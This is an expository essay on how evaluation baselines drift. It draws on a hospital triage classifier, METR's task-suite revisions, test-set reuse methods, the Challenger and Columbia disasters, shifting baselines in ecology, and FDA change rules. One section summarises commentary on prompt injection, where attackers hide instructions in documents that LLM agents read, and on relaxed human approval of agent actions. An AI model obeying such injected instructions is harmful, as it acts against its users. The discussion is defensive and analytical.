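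A rule that requires comparison with the original baseline can still fail if people can redefine "original". When Congress added that comparison to the law on cost overruns, it also permitted the department to revise the original estimate to match the current one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Resetting the Baseline* reports that the F-22A fighter was more than 50% above its original estimate but, because of this provision, did not count as a breach. The hospital would have the same problem if a routine reset could replace the January reference, so only a full reassessment of the classifier should replace it.

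## How can acceptance criteria be carried forward from version to version?

Storing the January reference helps patients only if the hospital still uses it when deciding on updates. There are four common ways to write the acceptance criterion:

- An absolute floor: sensitivity must be at least 0.85.
- A margin against the previous version: an update may lose at most 0.02 compared with the version in use.
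- A margin against the original: an update may lose at most 0.02 compared with January's version.
- A margin against the best version so far: an update may lose at most 0.02 compared with the best version the hospital has ever accepted.

Suppose the hospital can measure sensitivity exactly, January's version scores 0.90, and each update scores 0.01 lower than the one before.

| Update | Sensitivity | Margin against previous | Margin against original | Floor of 0.85 |
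|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | pass | pass | pass |
| 3 | 0.87 | pass | fail | pass |
| 5 | 0.85 | pass | fail | pass |
| 6 | 0.84 | pass | fail | fail |
| 10 | 0.80 | pass | fail | fail |

When the margin is measured against the previous version, all ten updates pass, and the hospital ends up missing 200 of every 1,000 urgent patients instead of 100. When it is measured against the original version, the decline stops at 0.88. With the floor, the decline stops at 0.85. The best-so-far rule gives the same result as the original-version rule here because January's version is still the best.

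These two rules set different minimums once the classifier improves. If an early update had reached 0.93, the best-so-far rule would reject anything below 0.91, while the original-version rule would still allow 0.88.

On a single unchanging test, a floor of 0.85 is the same as a margin of 0.05 against January's version, but the two can give different results when the patients change. Suppose this winter's patients are harder to assess, and January's version would catch only 80 of every 100 urgent cases among them. If no other version does better, an update that catches 79 passes all three relative rules but is well below the floor. It makes sense to require both, because the relative rules test whether an update made things worse and the floor tests whether the result is good enough.

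Measurement noise affects the best-so-far rule most. Suppose ten versions all have a true sensitivity of 0.90, and the hospital tests each on a fresh sample of 500 urgent patients. By luck, the highest of the ten scores will be about 0.92 on average. An equally good eleventh version then has to score about 0.90 to pass, and fails roughly half the time. Against the recorded score of one earlier version chosen in advance, it would fail about 15% of the time. The hospital can correct for this by testing the best version again on the same new patients as the candidate, instead of relying on its record score.

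### When the test has to change

All four rules depend on a score meaning the same thing from one month to the next, which stops being true when the hospital replaces the test. The hospital may have to replace a test that is saturated, leaked or out of date. A test is saturated when nearly every version passes nearly every case, so it can no longer distinguish between versions. It has leaked if its cases have ended up in the training data, and it is out of date if its cases no longer resemble the patients who arrive.

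Bridging means collecting enough results on both tests to connect the old scores to the new ones. The simplest design runs an old version and the current one on both tests:

| | January's test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| January's version | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Version in use | 0.97 | 0.85 |

January's version hasn't changed, so its drop of six points shows that the new test is harder. The version in use drops by twelve points. The extra six might mean that the harder test affects the two versions differently, or that the newer version had seen some of January's cases in training.

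The relative rules carry over easily. On the new test, the margin against the original allows scores down to 0.82. The 0.85 floor is harder to carry over, because January's version now scores below it. If the hospital chose 0.85 because it will not tolerate missing more than 15% of emergencies, the floor should stay at 0.85. If it chose 0.85 only because that was a little below January's score, it could lower the floor to 0.79. The hospital can't settle this by bridging, and it should decide before it sees how the next candidate scores.

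The other design is to re-score every archived version on the new test and discard the old scores. This takes more work but may be necessary for the best-so-far rule, since the best version on the old test may not be the best on the new one.

### METR's revisions of its task suite

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had to change its test repeatedly because the models keep improving. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model should complete half the time. Task length here means how long the task takes a human expert. METR fits a curve to each model's results,

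p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the January revision. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and left 102 of the old ones untouched. The number of tasks that take a human at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had scored before. These are some of the results:

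| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

No single factor would convert the old scores to the new ones, because the older models' scores fell and the newer models' rose. Comparisons between models changed too. The later GPT-4 version's horizon was more than 50% longer than the earlier one's on the old suite, but the two are almost level on the new suite. The confidence intervals are wide, so the old gap may never have been real, but an acceptance rule based on the point estimates would have given different verdicts on the two suites. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

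METR also moved to different testing software, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the two changes, it ran three models in all four combinations:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
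| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |

For o3, the new tasks account for most of the rise. The software made little difference on the new tasks, but GPT-4o and o3 both did significantly better under Vivaria on the old ones. The middle two columns are needed to separate the effect of the tasks from that of the software.

Scores can also change when neither the tasks nor the models do. In March, METR (2026) reported fixing a mistake in its curve fitting that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction cut them by up to 20%. The fitting method can also give a lower score for better results. When METR counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% sooner. Anyone who uses such a score as an acceptance criterion should also look at the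 results on individual tasks.

METR checked for leakage much as in the hospital example. About 15% of its tasks are public. On the private tasks alone, most models' horizons stayed within 5–10% of their usual values, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. The gap came almost entirely from a few optimisation problems, which suit this model, and METR suspects that it shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

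By then the suite was close to saturation. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. With an interval that wide, a rule requiring a safety review at eight hours could not be applied with any confidence. In May, METR added a warning to its public results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The page still offers both the original and revised estimates, so readers can see what the revision changed.

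The next revision came in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some in which METR's researchers judge the quality of the model's work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Where people do the scoring, a bridge between versions also has to account for differences between scorers, since a stricter panel would lower scores just as a weaker model would.

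Trends seem to survive such changes better than individual scores do. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But that analysis kept the same tasks. METR's January revision changed them, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

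A time horizon would be an awkward unit for a margin even if it could be measured perfectly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A rule that allowed a fixed percentage drop in the horizon would allow different losses of ability at different points on the scale.

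### When the old version no longer runs

METR left out 19 of its 33 models because some had been far from the frontier when they came out, some were no longer available to the public, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR had to use the old testing software to run two others, an early GPT-4 version and o1-preview, on the new tasks. A few months later it couldn't have run them, because their developer had withdrawn them.

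For its long-run trend, METR joined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new estimates for later models. The doubling time was about 196 days, the same as before. Both trends share their first three points, so the match is weaker confirmation than it appears. If those three models' horizons had also fallen by a third or more on the new suite, as those of the two GPT-4 versions did, the joined trend would be steeper.

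Stored results can replace a missing model for some purposes. METR could correct its curve-fitting mistake for every model because the calculation needs only the record of successes and failures. Similarly, if the hospital finds ten mislabelled cases in January's test, it can re-score January's version from its saved outputs, but it cannot find out what that version would have output for a new patient.

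The hospital could then compare the January and December versions only indirectly. Suppose June's version scored 0.01 below January's on the old test, and December's scores 0.015 below June's on the new one. Adding the two gives an estimated loss of 0.025, which exceeds the 0.02 margin. But the uncertainty also adds up, as it does along a chain of drug trials, and the sum is valid only if January's lead over June would have been the same on the new test. That assumption can be badly wrong, as it was for METR's two GPT-4 versions.

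### Reusing one test set

New labelled cases are expensive, so a hospital may want to test every monthly update on the same stored cases. This is safe if the supplier never learns anything from the results. But the supplier usually sees a score, keeps the changes that raised it and drops the rest. Some of those changes raised the score only because they happened to suit the patients in the test set. Over many updates these chance gains add up, and the score rises faster than the classifier improves.

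*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates an attack on the public leaderboard of a machine-learning competition. The attacker submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each case. Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 submissions, the final score is about 61% by a rough calculation. On new cases the method gets 50%, because it has learned only the answers to the test.

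Their remedy, the Ladder, limits what participants learn:

1. The organiser computes the new submission's error rate on the hidden cases.
2. If it is lower than the best published error by more than a set step, the organiser publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step. It becomes the new best.
3. Otherwise the organiser publishes the old best again.

With a step of 0.01, the Ladder's published score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions arrive. Under an ordinary leaderboard, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 can make the error in the published score ten times as large. Under the Ladder, the limit on this error rises by only about a quarter.

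Blum and Hardt also re-ran a real competition with 1,785 valid submissions, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. The rankings barely changed. This shows that the method does little harm to honest participants, but it can't show much about how well the method prevents overfitting, because the original competition had little of it. Reusing test data often does less harm than theory allows, and they suggest one reason is that people who only check whether their latest model clearly beats their best one are already following the Ladder's rule.

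The protection weakens if one participant can open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. A supplier would have a similar advantage if it served ten hospitals that all used the same test set and each reported results separately.

The Ladder is a best-so-far rule that requires an improvement, but the hospital accepts updates that are slightly worse. Any number of updates can pass a "no worse" test, so the limit of about 100 published improvements no longer applies. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) offers a method that works with any of the relative criteria. The developer learns only whether each update passed, and the method limits the probability of approving even one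 unacceptable update.

In a simulation without such a limit, a developer started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse, and tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases. Whenever a change passed, the developer pushed further in the same direction. Testing each change separately at the 10% level approved at least one inferior model in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

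One correction is to divide the 10% error allowance equally among all the tests that could ever take place, but good updates would then rarely pass. The developer's next update may depend on every earlier answer, so 15 rounds of yes-or-no answers allow for 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 different tests, each with an error allowance of about three in a million.

Feng and colleagues recover much of that lost power in two ways. When an update passes, its share of the allowance goes to later tests. The procedure also accounts for the overlap in errors on the test set between successive versions, which tend to be similar. In a second simulation, with 800 test cases and mostly good updates, the simple correction approved an average of two out of up to 15 updates. Passing on the allowance raised this to 4.5, and the best method, which also requires the developer to declare an update plan in advance, reached 5.5.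 The final model had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 under the simple correction. When the task was to predict dangerously low blood pressure from intensive-care records, the methods ranked in the same order but the gaps were smaller.

The criterion in these simulations is also useful for the hospital. Each update had to beat the original model by a set amount, which rose by 0.01 after every approval. In the triage example, an update might first have to beat 0.90, the next one 0.91 and the one after that 0.92. Every update is compared with January's version, but the supplier can't give up the gains it has already demonstrated.

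However, a supplier whose update fails gets no score to help explain why, and everyone has to agree on the number of tests in advance. The method also assumes the stored cases still represent the patients the classifier will see. If the hospital's patients have changed, it needs new cases anyway, and it should collect them while January's version can still run on them.

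## Why do people stop noticing that the reference has moved?

These rules won't protect patients if the hospital's staff no longer think of January's standard as the one that counts. People can lose sight of a standard in two ways.

A group can see that something has departed from its standard, find an explanation, and widen the range it accepts. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of NASA's decisions before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The reference can also move without anyone deciding to accept a change, because newcomers never saw the earlier state and take the one they find as normal. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named this shifting baseline syndrome in a 1995 essay.

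Suppose the triage classifier used to miss 10 of every 100 urgent patients and now misses 20. If the safety team normalized the decline, its minutes will show that members discussed the extra misses over a series of meetings and accepted them. If the baseline shifted, the minutes will contain no such discussion, because everyone who remembers the earlier rate has left.

### The seals on Challenger's boosters

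Workers at the launch site assembled each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters from segments. Each joint between segments (a "field joint") had two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup, to keep the burning gas inside, and a layer of putty to shield the rings from the heat. A similar joint held the nozzle. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the original standard was no damage to them.

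Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had doubts about the joint before the shuttle first flew in April 1981. In a 1977 pressure test, it opened by up to 0.052 inches when it should have closed, and they called the design unacceptable that year and again in 1979. Thiokol thought the problem was smaller than they did, and the joint stayed as it was.

| Flight | What inspectors found | What happened next |
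|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring | Nobody raised it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and NASA agreed to fly with some erosion |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot behind several primary rings, and heat damage to a backup ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
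| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had lost 0.032 | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The 0.090-inch limit was new in 1984. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still held, so Thiokol could claim a safety margin, though only about 5%. Thiokol was now comparing the worst damage it expected with the damage a ring could survive, although the design had allowed for no damage. Then the nozzle ring on 51-B eroded almost twice as far as the limit. The engineers explained this too. The limit assumed that the ring sealed, and this one hadn't, because a weak leak check before launch had failed to expose a bad seal. They raised the pressure of the leak check, and the flights continued.

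That remedy had a drawback they already knew about. The leak check blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas through to the rings, so damage became ordinary partly because of a safety check. Nozzle-joint problems occurred on 12% of flights with a test pressure of 50 pounds per square inch, 56% at 100 pounds, and 88% at 200. Counting every sign of heat or erosion in either kind of joint, the Commission's flight table shows damage on 2 of the first 8 flights whose boosters NASA recovered, and on 12 of the next 15.

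The same thing happened in the paperwork. NASA formally stopped counting the second O-ring as a reliable backup in December 1982, yet in February 1985 the chart shown to senior officials still listed "redundancy" as a reason to fly. The chart, a one-page summary of an 18-page analysis, left out the effect of cold weather. A member of the Commission later suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, that his criteria for flight had loosened as the damage increased. Mulloy agreed, at least for the case in which the primary ring had failed to seal. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. When the Commission asked why, the engineer Brian Russell said he had been asked to do it.

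On the night before Challenger's last launch, managers looked at temperature only among the flights with damaged field joints and saw no pattern. They left out the undamaged flights, which were the reference they needed. All four flights at 63 °F or below had damage, compared with 3 of the 20 at 66 °F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 0.3%. Challenger launched on January 28, 1986, with its joints at 31 °F. A field joint failed, and all seven crew members died.

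The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette because each safe flight made people more willing to accept the same risk again. The 24 safe flights were only weak evidence of safety. Even if the chance of disaster had been 5% per flight, there would have been a 29% chance of 24 successes in a row.

### Foam on Columbia

Insulating foam covered the space shuttle's external fuel tank. The design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris and required the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles to withstand only trivial impacts. On the first flight, debris damaged so many tiles that NASA replaced more than 300. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counts foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which images exist. Some of the largest pieces came from the left "bipod ramp", near where the shuttle was attached to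 the tank. That ramp lost foam on 7 of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about one in ten.

NASA's label for the problem changed over the years. At first, each known loss of foam from the ramp was an "in-flight anomaly", which had to be fixed or proved harmless before the next launch. After the first one, in 1983, NASA closed the anomaly by repairing the tiles and did nothing about the foam. By 1990 reviewers were calling foam strikes a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work between flights. In early 1992 a shuttle launched while the previous flight's foam anomaly was still open. That June, a piece measuring about 26 by 10 inches came off and left the largest area of tile damage in the programme's history. One NASA office closed the case as an "accepted flight risk", while another called it no safety issue at all. An accepted risk is still a danger, but the Columbia Accident Investigation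 Board found that managers came to use the two labels almost interchangeably.

In 1993 NASA began to describe foam damage in its files as "in-family", or within past experience. Damage in 1997 was bad enough to count as "out of family", and engineers spent nine flights testing changes to the foam. NASA closed the case once shedding was back to an "acceptable level", which was roughly the level of earlier flights. By then NASA was comparing shedding with what was normal on past flights, although the design rule had allowed none.

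When the ramp lost foam again in October 2002, managers assigned an "action" to find the cause instead of declaring an anomaly. The deadline slipped until after the next two missions. According to slides at the next flight review, foam had never caused serious damage in 112 flights. A safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramp would keep its foam, but it left three known losses and the flights without usable pictures out of its calculation. Columbia flew the second of those two missions. Foam struck its wing during launch on January 16, 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven people.

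"In-family" is a very loose reference. It works like a growing window from which people remember mainly the worst value. Suppose the hospital treated any week as normal if it had already had a worse one. Even if the classifier never changed, week n would set a new record for missed patients with probability 1/n (ignoring ties), so the expected number of records in a year is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/52 ≈ 4.5. Chance alone would raise the limit three or four times on average after the first week, and the limit would never fall.

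### Hindsight and rival explanations

Both sets of investigators already knew the outcome when they chose which documents to quote. Their readers see the warnings that came before a disaster and few of those that came to nothing. Michael Weeks, the NASA official who approved a waiver for the booster joint in 1983, recalled that people then saw the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme. An organisation that accepts a hundred anomalies and is wrong about one may have judged well on the whole, but an accident report cannot show this.

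For foam, managers could also have pointed to a published estimate. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback put the chance of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight and attributed roughly 40% of that to debris, so the risk from debris was about 1 in 2,500 per flight. However, the study covered the tiles, whereas the foam that destroyed Columbia hit a carbon panel on the edge of the wing.

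The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the pattern of known ramp losses, five of seven on Columbia, was probably a result of where the cameras were. At first the pattern had looked to the Board like a trend that NASA should have spotted, but Columbia had carried a camera for longer than most of the other shuttles. Columbia made a quarter of all flights, so if losses were random, it would have five or more of the seven only about 1% of the time. Counting only flights with usable pictures, Columbia made over a third, which raises the chance to about 5%.

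But hindsight doesn't explain all the criticism. The rule against shedding debris was written before the first launch, and checking a flight against it didn't require knowing the future. Some people also objected at the time. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the O-ring work with the word "HELP!"

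Boisjoly and Ebeling also complicate Vaughan's account. She argued that NASA's managers were not knowingly gambling with lives to keep to a schedule. They followed the agency's procedures, and each decision looked reasonable given the one before. But Boisjoly and Ebeling belonged to the same technical community and did not come to see erosion as normal. The request to close an unsolved problem is also hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that the joint was safe.

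The Presidential Commission explained the final decision differently, finding that the people who made it didn't know the recent history of the O-rings or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission was harsher on the level below, concluding that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were dangerous but failed to tell senior officials.

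Vaughan's account is consistent with much of this, because different people knew different things. A project office can come to accept O-ring erosion as routine and therefore send its superiors one page about it instead of eighteen. Her account explains the years of readiness reviews better than the night before the launch, when Thiokol's engineers argued against launching and were overruled.

### When nobody remembers the earlier state

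Pauly was concerned about fisheries scientists, who tended to judge a fish stock against its size when their own careers began. The reference could therefore move without anyone approving a change. Each generation could see a moderate decline, and nobody would add the declines together.

The same thing could happen to the hospital's safety team through ordinary turnover. If a fifth of its members leave each year, regardless of how long they have worked there, about a third of those who assessed the classifier will still be there after five years. Their replacements will have learned what is normal from a later version of it.

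The best-known test comes from Mexico, where Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues (2005) interviewed 108 fishers from three generations for *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California*. The oldest group named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and four times as many depleted fishing sites. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. A longer career offers more chances of a record day, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had once been common.

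Later interviews in the same region found a similar difference. According to *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California*, older fishers tended to report a steeper decline since 1970 than younger ones. In Brazil, *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that 73% of older beach-seine fishers considered one shark species overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare. People who mistakenly think a species has always been rare have no reason to ask why it declined.

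Differences between age groups are weak evidence on their own, since old people may exaggerate how good things used to be. *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (Papworth, Rist and colleagues, 2009) therefore requires both that the environment has really changed and that the changes people perceive agree with biological data. It also separates generational amnesia, in which the young never learn about past conditions, from personal amnesia, in which people forget what they saw themselves. The paper reported signs of both in British people's perceptions of bird populations.

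In a larger British study, participants used online questionnaires to rank ten bird species by how common they were at the time of the survey and when the participants were 18. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* presents the results as evidence for the syndrome. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), all age groups had similar views of the present, but older people's accounts of the past agreed better with the bird records, even though they had to think back further. Part of the difference may arise because a 25-year-old, for example, has to recall a change over only seven years, which is probably small and easy to get wrong.

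The evidence is weaker still for professionals. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021) reports interviews with 44 people who manage or monitor birds in England, some of them volunteers. The interviewees estimated the current and maximum abundance of six species and said how many birds there ought to be. Their experience had no significant effect on any of these answers. The sample was small, but a power analysis suggested that any effect a larger study might detect would be too small to matter in practice. The only hint of generational amnesia was in answers about the conservation priority of one of the six species.

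One possible reason is that people who monitor birds for a living, unlike most fishers, work with survey records from before their own time. The study didn't test this. If it is right, a hospital team that regularly sees January's results should be better placed to notice that the reference has moved than one that relies on memory.

### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

Expectations can also shift within a few years, much faster than generations change. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted posts about the weather and compared the temperature with the 1981–1990 average for the same place and time of year. They checked whether people commented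 less on an unusual temperature if their county had had several years of it.

After more than five consecutive years of unusual cold, a cold week no longer attracted extra posts. Comment on humid heat declined even sooner, though the estimates for heat were less precise. The results suggest that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to years two to four.

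People had stopped remarking on extreme temperatures, but the temperatures still worsened their mood. The study measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather and found that extreme temperatures made them more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. Hospital staff could likewise stop complaining about a classifier that has not improved, so a fall in complaints is poor evidence of improvement.

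In effect, Moore and colleagues estimated the lag of a sliding reference. If the reference is centred four years back and a county warms by 0.05 °C a year, the weather will always seem about 0.2 °C warmer than expected, whether the total warming is one degree or four. They ran 40 climate simulations of a high-emissions future and compared each year with a sliding reference. On average, the weather would seem cooler than expected in 26% of years, despite very large warming relative to a fixed reference.

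The study measures what people post, which is only a rough guide to what they know. Someone who no longer tweets about a mild January may still know that winters used to be colder. The study also compared counties with different histories instead of following individuals, so some of the fading could come from people moving or joining Twitter. Neither problem undermines the finding that public comment, which is what officials and journalists see, fades within a few years.

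### Trusting AI systems because nothing has gone wrong yet

Software engineers took up Vaughan's idea before the current generation of AI. Luu (2015), in *Normalization of deviance*, used anecdotes from his career to argue that software companies routinely come to tolerate practices that would alarm an outsider.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies the idea to large language models in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He describes the deviance as a gradual over-reliance on the models' outputs, especially in agents, which act on their own outputs by sending messages or running code. He considers the models unreliable components that don't always follow instructions, particularly under prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Yet companies let model outputs trigger consequential actions,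 and when this goes well they relax their controls or drop human approval.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a short commentary on Rehberger's essay, Willison (2025) notes that no prompt injection attack had yet caused enough economic harm to make headlines, and wonders whether anyone will care until one does. He also quotes Rehberger's central charge, that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

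This is Feynman's point about Russian roulette. An agent that makes a serious mistake on average once in 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without one. A clean record is even less informative about attacks because an attacker, unlike a faulty O-ring, can wait until the agent has access to something valuable. A year in which nobody tried an attack reveals very little about what would happen if somebody did.

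The comparison with NASA is imperfect in one respect. NASA's engineers found burnt rubber after many flights and had to explain it before they could accept it, but a company that stops asking a person to approve an agent's actions may never see any damage to explain. This is closer to the practical drift of the self-taxiing aircraft, whose operators loosen a limit and notice no ill effects. Showing normalization in Vaughan's sense would require records of people escalating a fault at first and later accepting the same kind of fault. Rehberger's argument is a plausible warning about where such records might turn up, but it would be stronger if it included some.

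### Independent review and kept records

Each account calls for a different safeguard. NASA had measured the O-ring erosion to a thousandth of an inch, so another sensor would have done little to change the minds of people who already had an explanation for the readings. The booster project lacked a reviewer who didn't share that explanation and had the power to stop a launch. Having a safety department doesn't guarantee such a reviewer. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that in the years before Columbia's loss, safety staff were silent about the foam and so could not provide the "checks and balances" that were their job.

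Someone outside the hospital's safety team should therefore review the team's decisions from time to time, starting with the January criterion and every departure from it. A reviewer who sees only the latest departure, along with the team's reasons for accepting it, will probably accept it too. It also helps if the team writes down in advance what result would make it withdraw the classifier. Thiokol's erosion limit could have served that purpose, but when an O-ring exceeded it, the engineers explained why it didn't apply.

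An outside reviewer is less help against a shifting baseline, because a newcomer doesn't remember the earlier state either. The remedy is to keep the old data and make people look at them. Two of the seven known foam losses from the left bipod ramp went unnoticed for about a decade, until the accident board asked NASA to go back through its stored images. But records are not much use if nobody consults them. In 1988, after debris struck the shuttle Atlantis, mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. In 2003, managers declined to have Columbia's crew look for damage or to request pictures from orbit. The board saw this as a failure of institutional memory, and the case suggests that the two processes can operate in the same organisation.

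January's results should therefore appear on the chart staff use every week, so that newcomers learn about the earlier state without asking.

The hospital can also test whether its reviewers' standards have moved. It could remove the dates from some alarms from the first months after the January assessment and mix them in with December's. If reviewers who were there in January now clear cases that they once escalated, the team has probably normalized them. If those reviewers still escalate the old cases and only the newer staff clear them, a shifted baseline is the more likely explanation. The test needs a fair number of cases, because a reviewer's judgment of the same case can vary randomly from day to day.

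## What must a changed system be compared with under medical, banking and EU rules?

Regulators see only the changes that people report to them. For most updates, the manufacturer or bank compares the changed system with an earlier state to decide whether to report anything. The rules differ on which earlier state to use and whether to count small changes together.

### US medical devices and the last cleared version

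Most medical AI reaches the US market through a notification called a 510(k). The FDA clears a product if the manufacturer shows that it is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) if it later makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use.

The FDA's 2017 guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device* helps manufacturers apply that test to software. In slides on its guidance, the FDA tells them to compare the modified device with the unmodified one "as most recently cleared by FDA". That version therefore remains the comparator even if the manufacturer has released ten modified versions since.

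Small changes count together. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2016), summarising the draft software guidance, told clients to repeat the comparison at every change and to assess the cumulative impact of all changes since the most recently cleared 510(k).

Suppose the FDA cleared January's triage classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90. The FDA sets no threshold for lost sensitivity, but the supplier has decided that a loss of more than 0.03 could significantly affect the classifier's effectiveness. If each update loses 0.01, the supplier can release three without telling the FDA. The fourth brings sensitivity to 0.86, a loss of 0.04 since clearance, and needs a new 510(k). If each update were compared only with the previous version, none would need one.

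This is a good rule against baseline creep, but the supplier adds up the changes itself. It chooses the threshold, measures the loss and keeps its reasoning in its own files, which the FDA will see only during an inspection or with the next submission. Arnold & Porter note that a 510(k) for a device with several modifications should also describe the earlier ones that didn't need a submission.

Clearance also resets the count. If the FDA clears the version at 0.86, the supplier can let performance fall to 0.83 before it has to submit again. This reset differs from the automatic ones in drift detectors because the agency has reviewed the evidence. The protection that review gives depends on the predicate, which the supplier proposes. If the predicate is a competitor's weaker product, the review might miss the loss of 0.04 that a comparison with January's version would expose.

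### Change plans that the FDA authorises in advance

Monthly retraining fits awkwardly into this system, so the FDA now lets manufacturers agree on future changes at the start, in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) explains these plans. A manufacturer with an authorised plan can update its software without a new marketing application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Changes outside the plan go through the usual test.

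A plan has three parts: a description of the modifications the manufacturer intends to make, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. In the assessment, the manufacturer compares the device as changed by each modification with the version that has none, and considers the combined effect of making them all. The FDA can therefore examine the total change before the first update is released.

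Whether small losses can still add up depends on the acceptance criteria in the protocol, which the manufacturer proposes and the FDA reviews. A plan might require every retrained version of the triage classifier to reach a sensitivity of 0.88 on a locked test set, which would stop the decline at that level. Another plan might allow each version to score up to 0.02 below the one in use, which would let small losses add up as they did under the Reset policy in Feng, Emerson and Simon's simulations. A careful reviewer would object to the second plan, but has to notice the problem from the written plan, before any update has reduced sensitivity.

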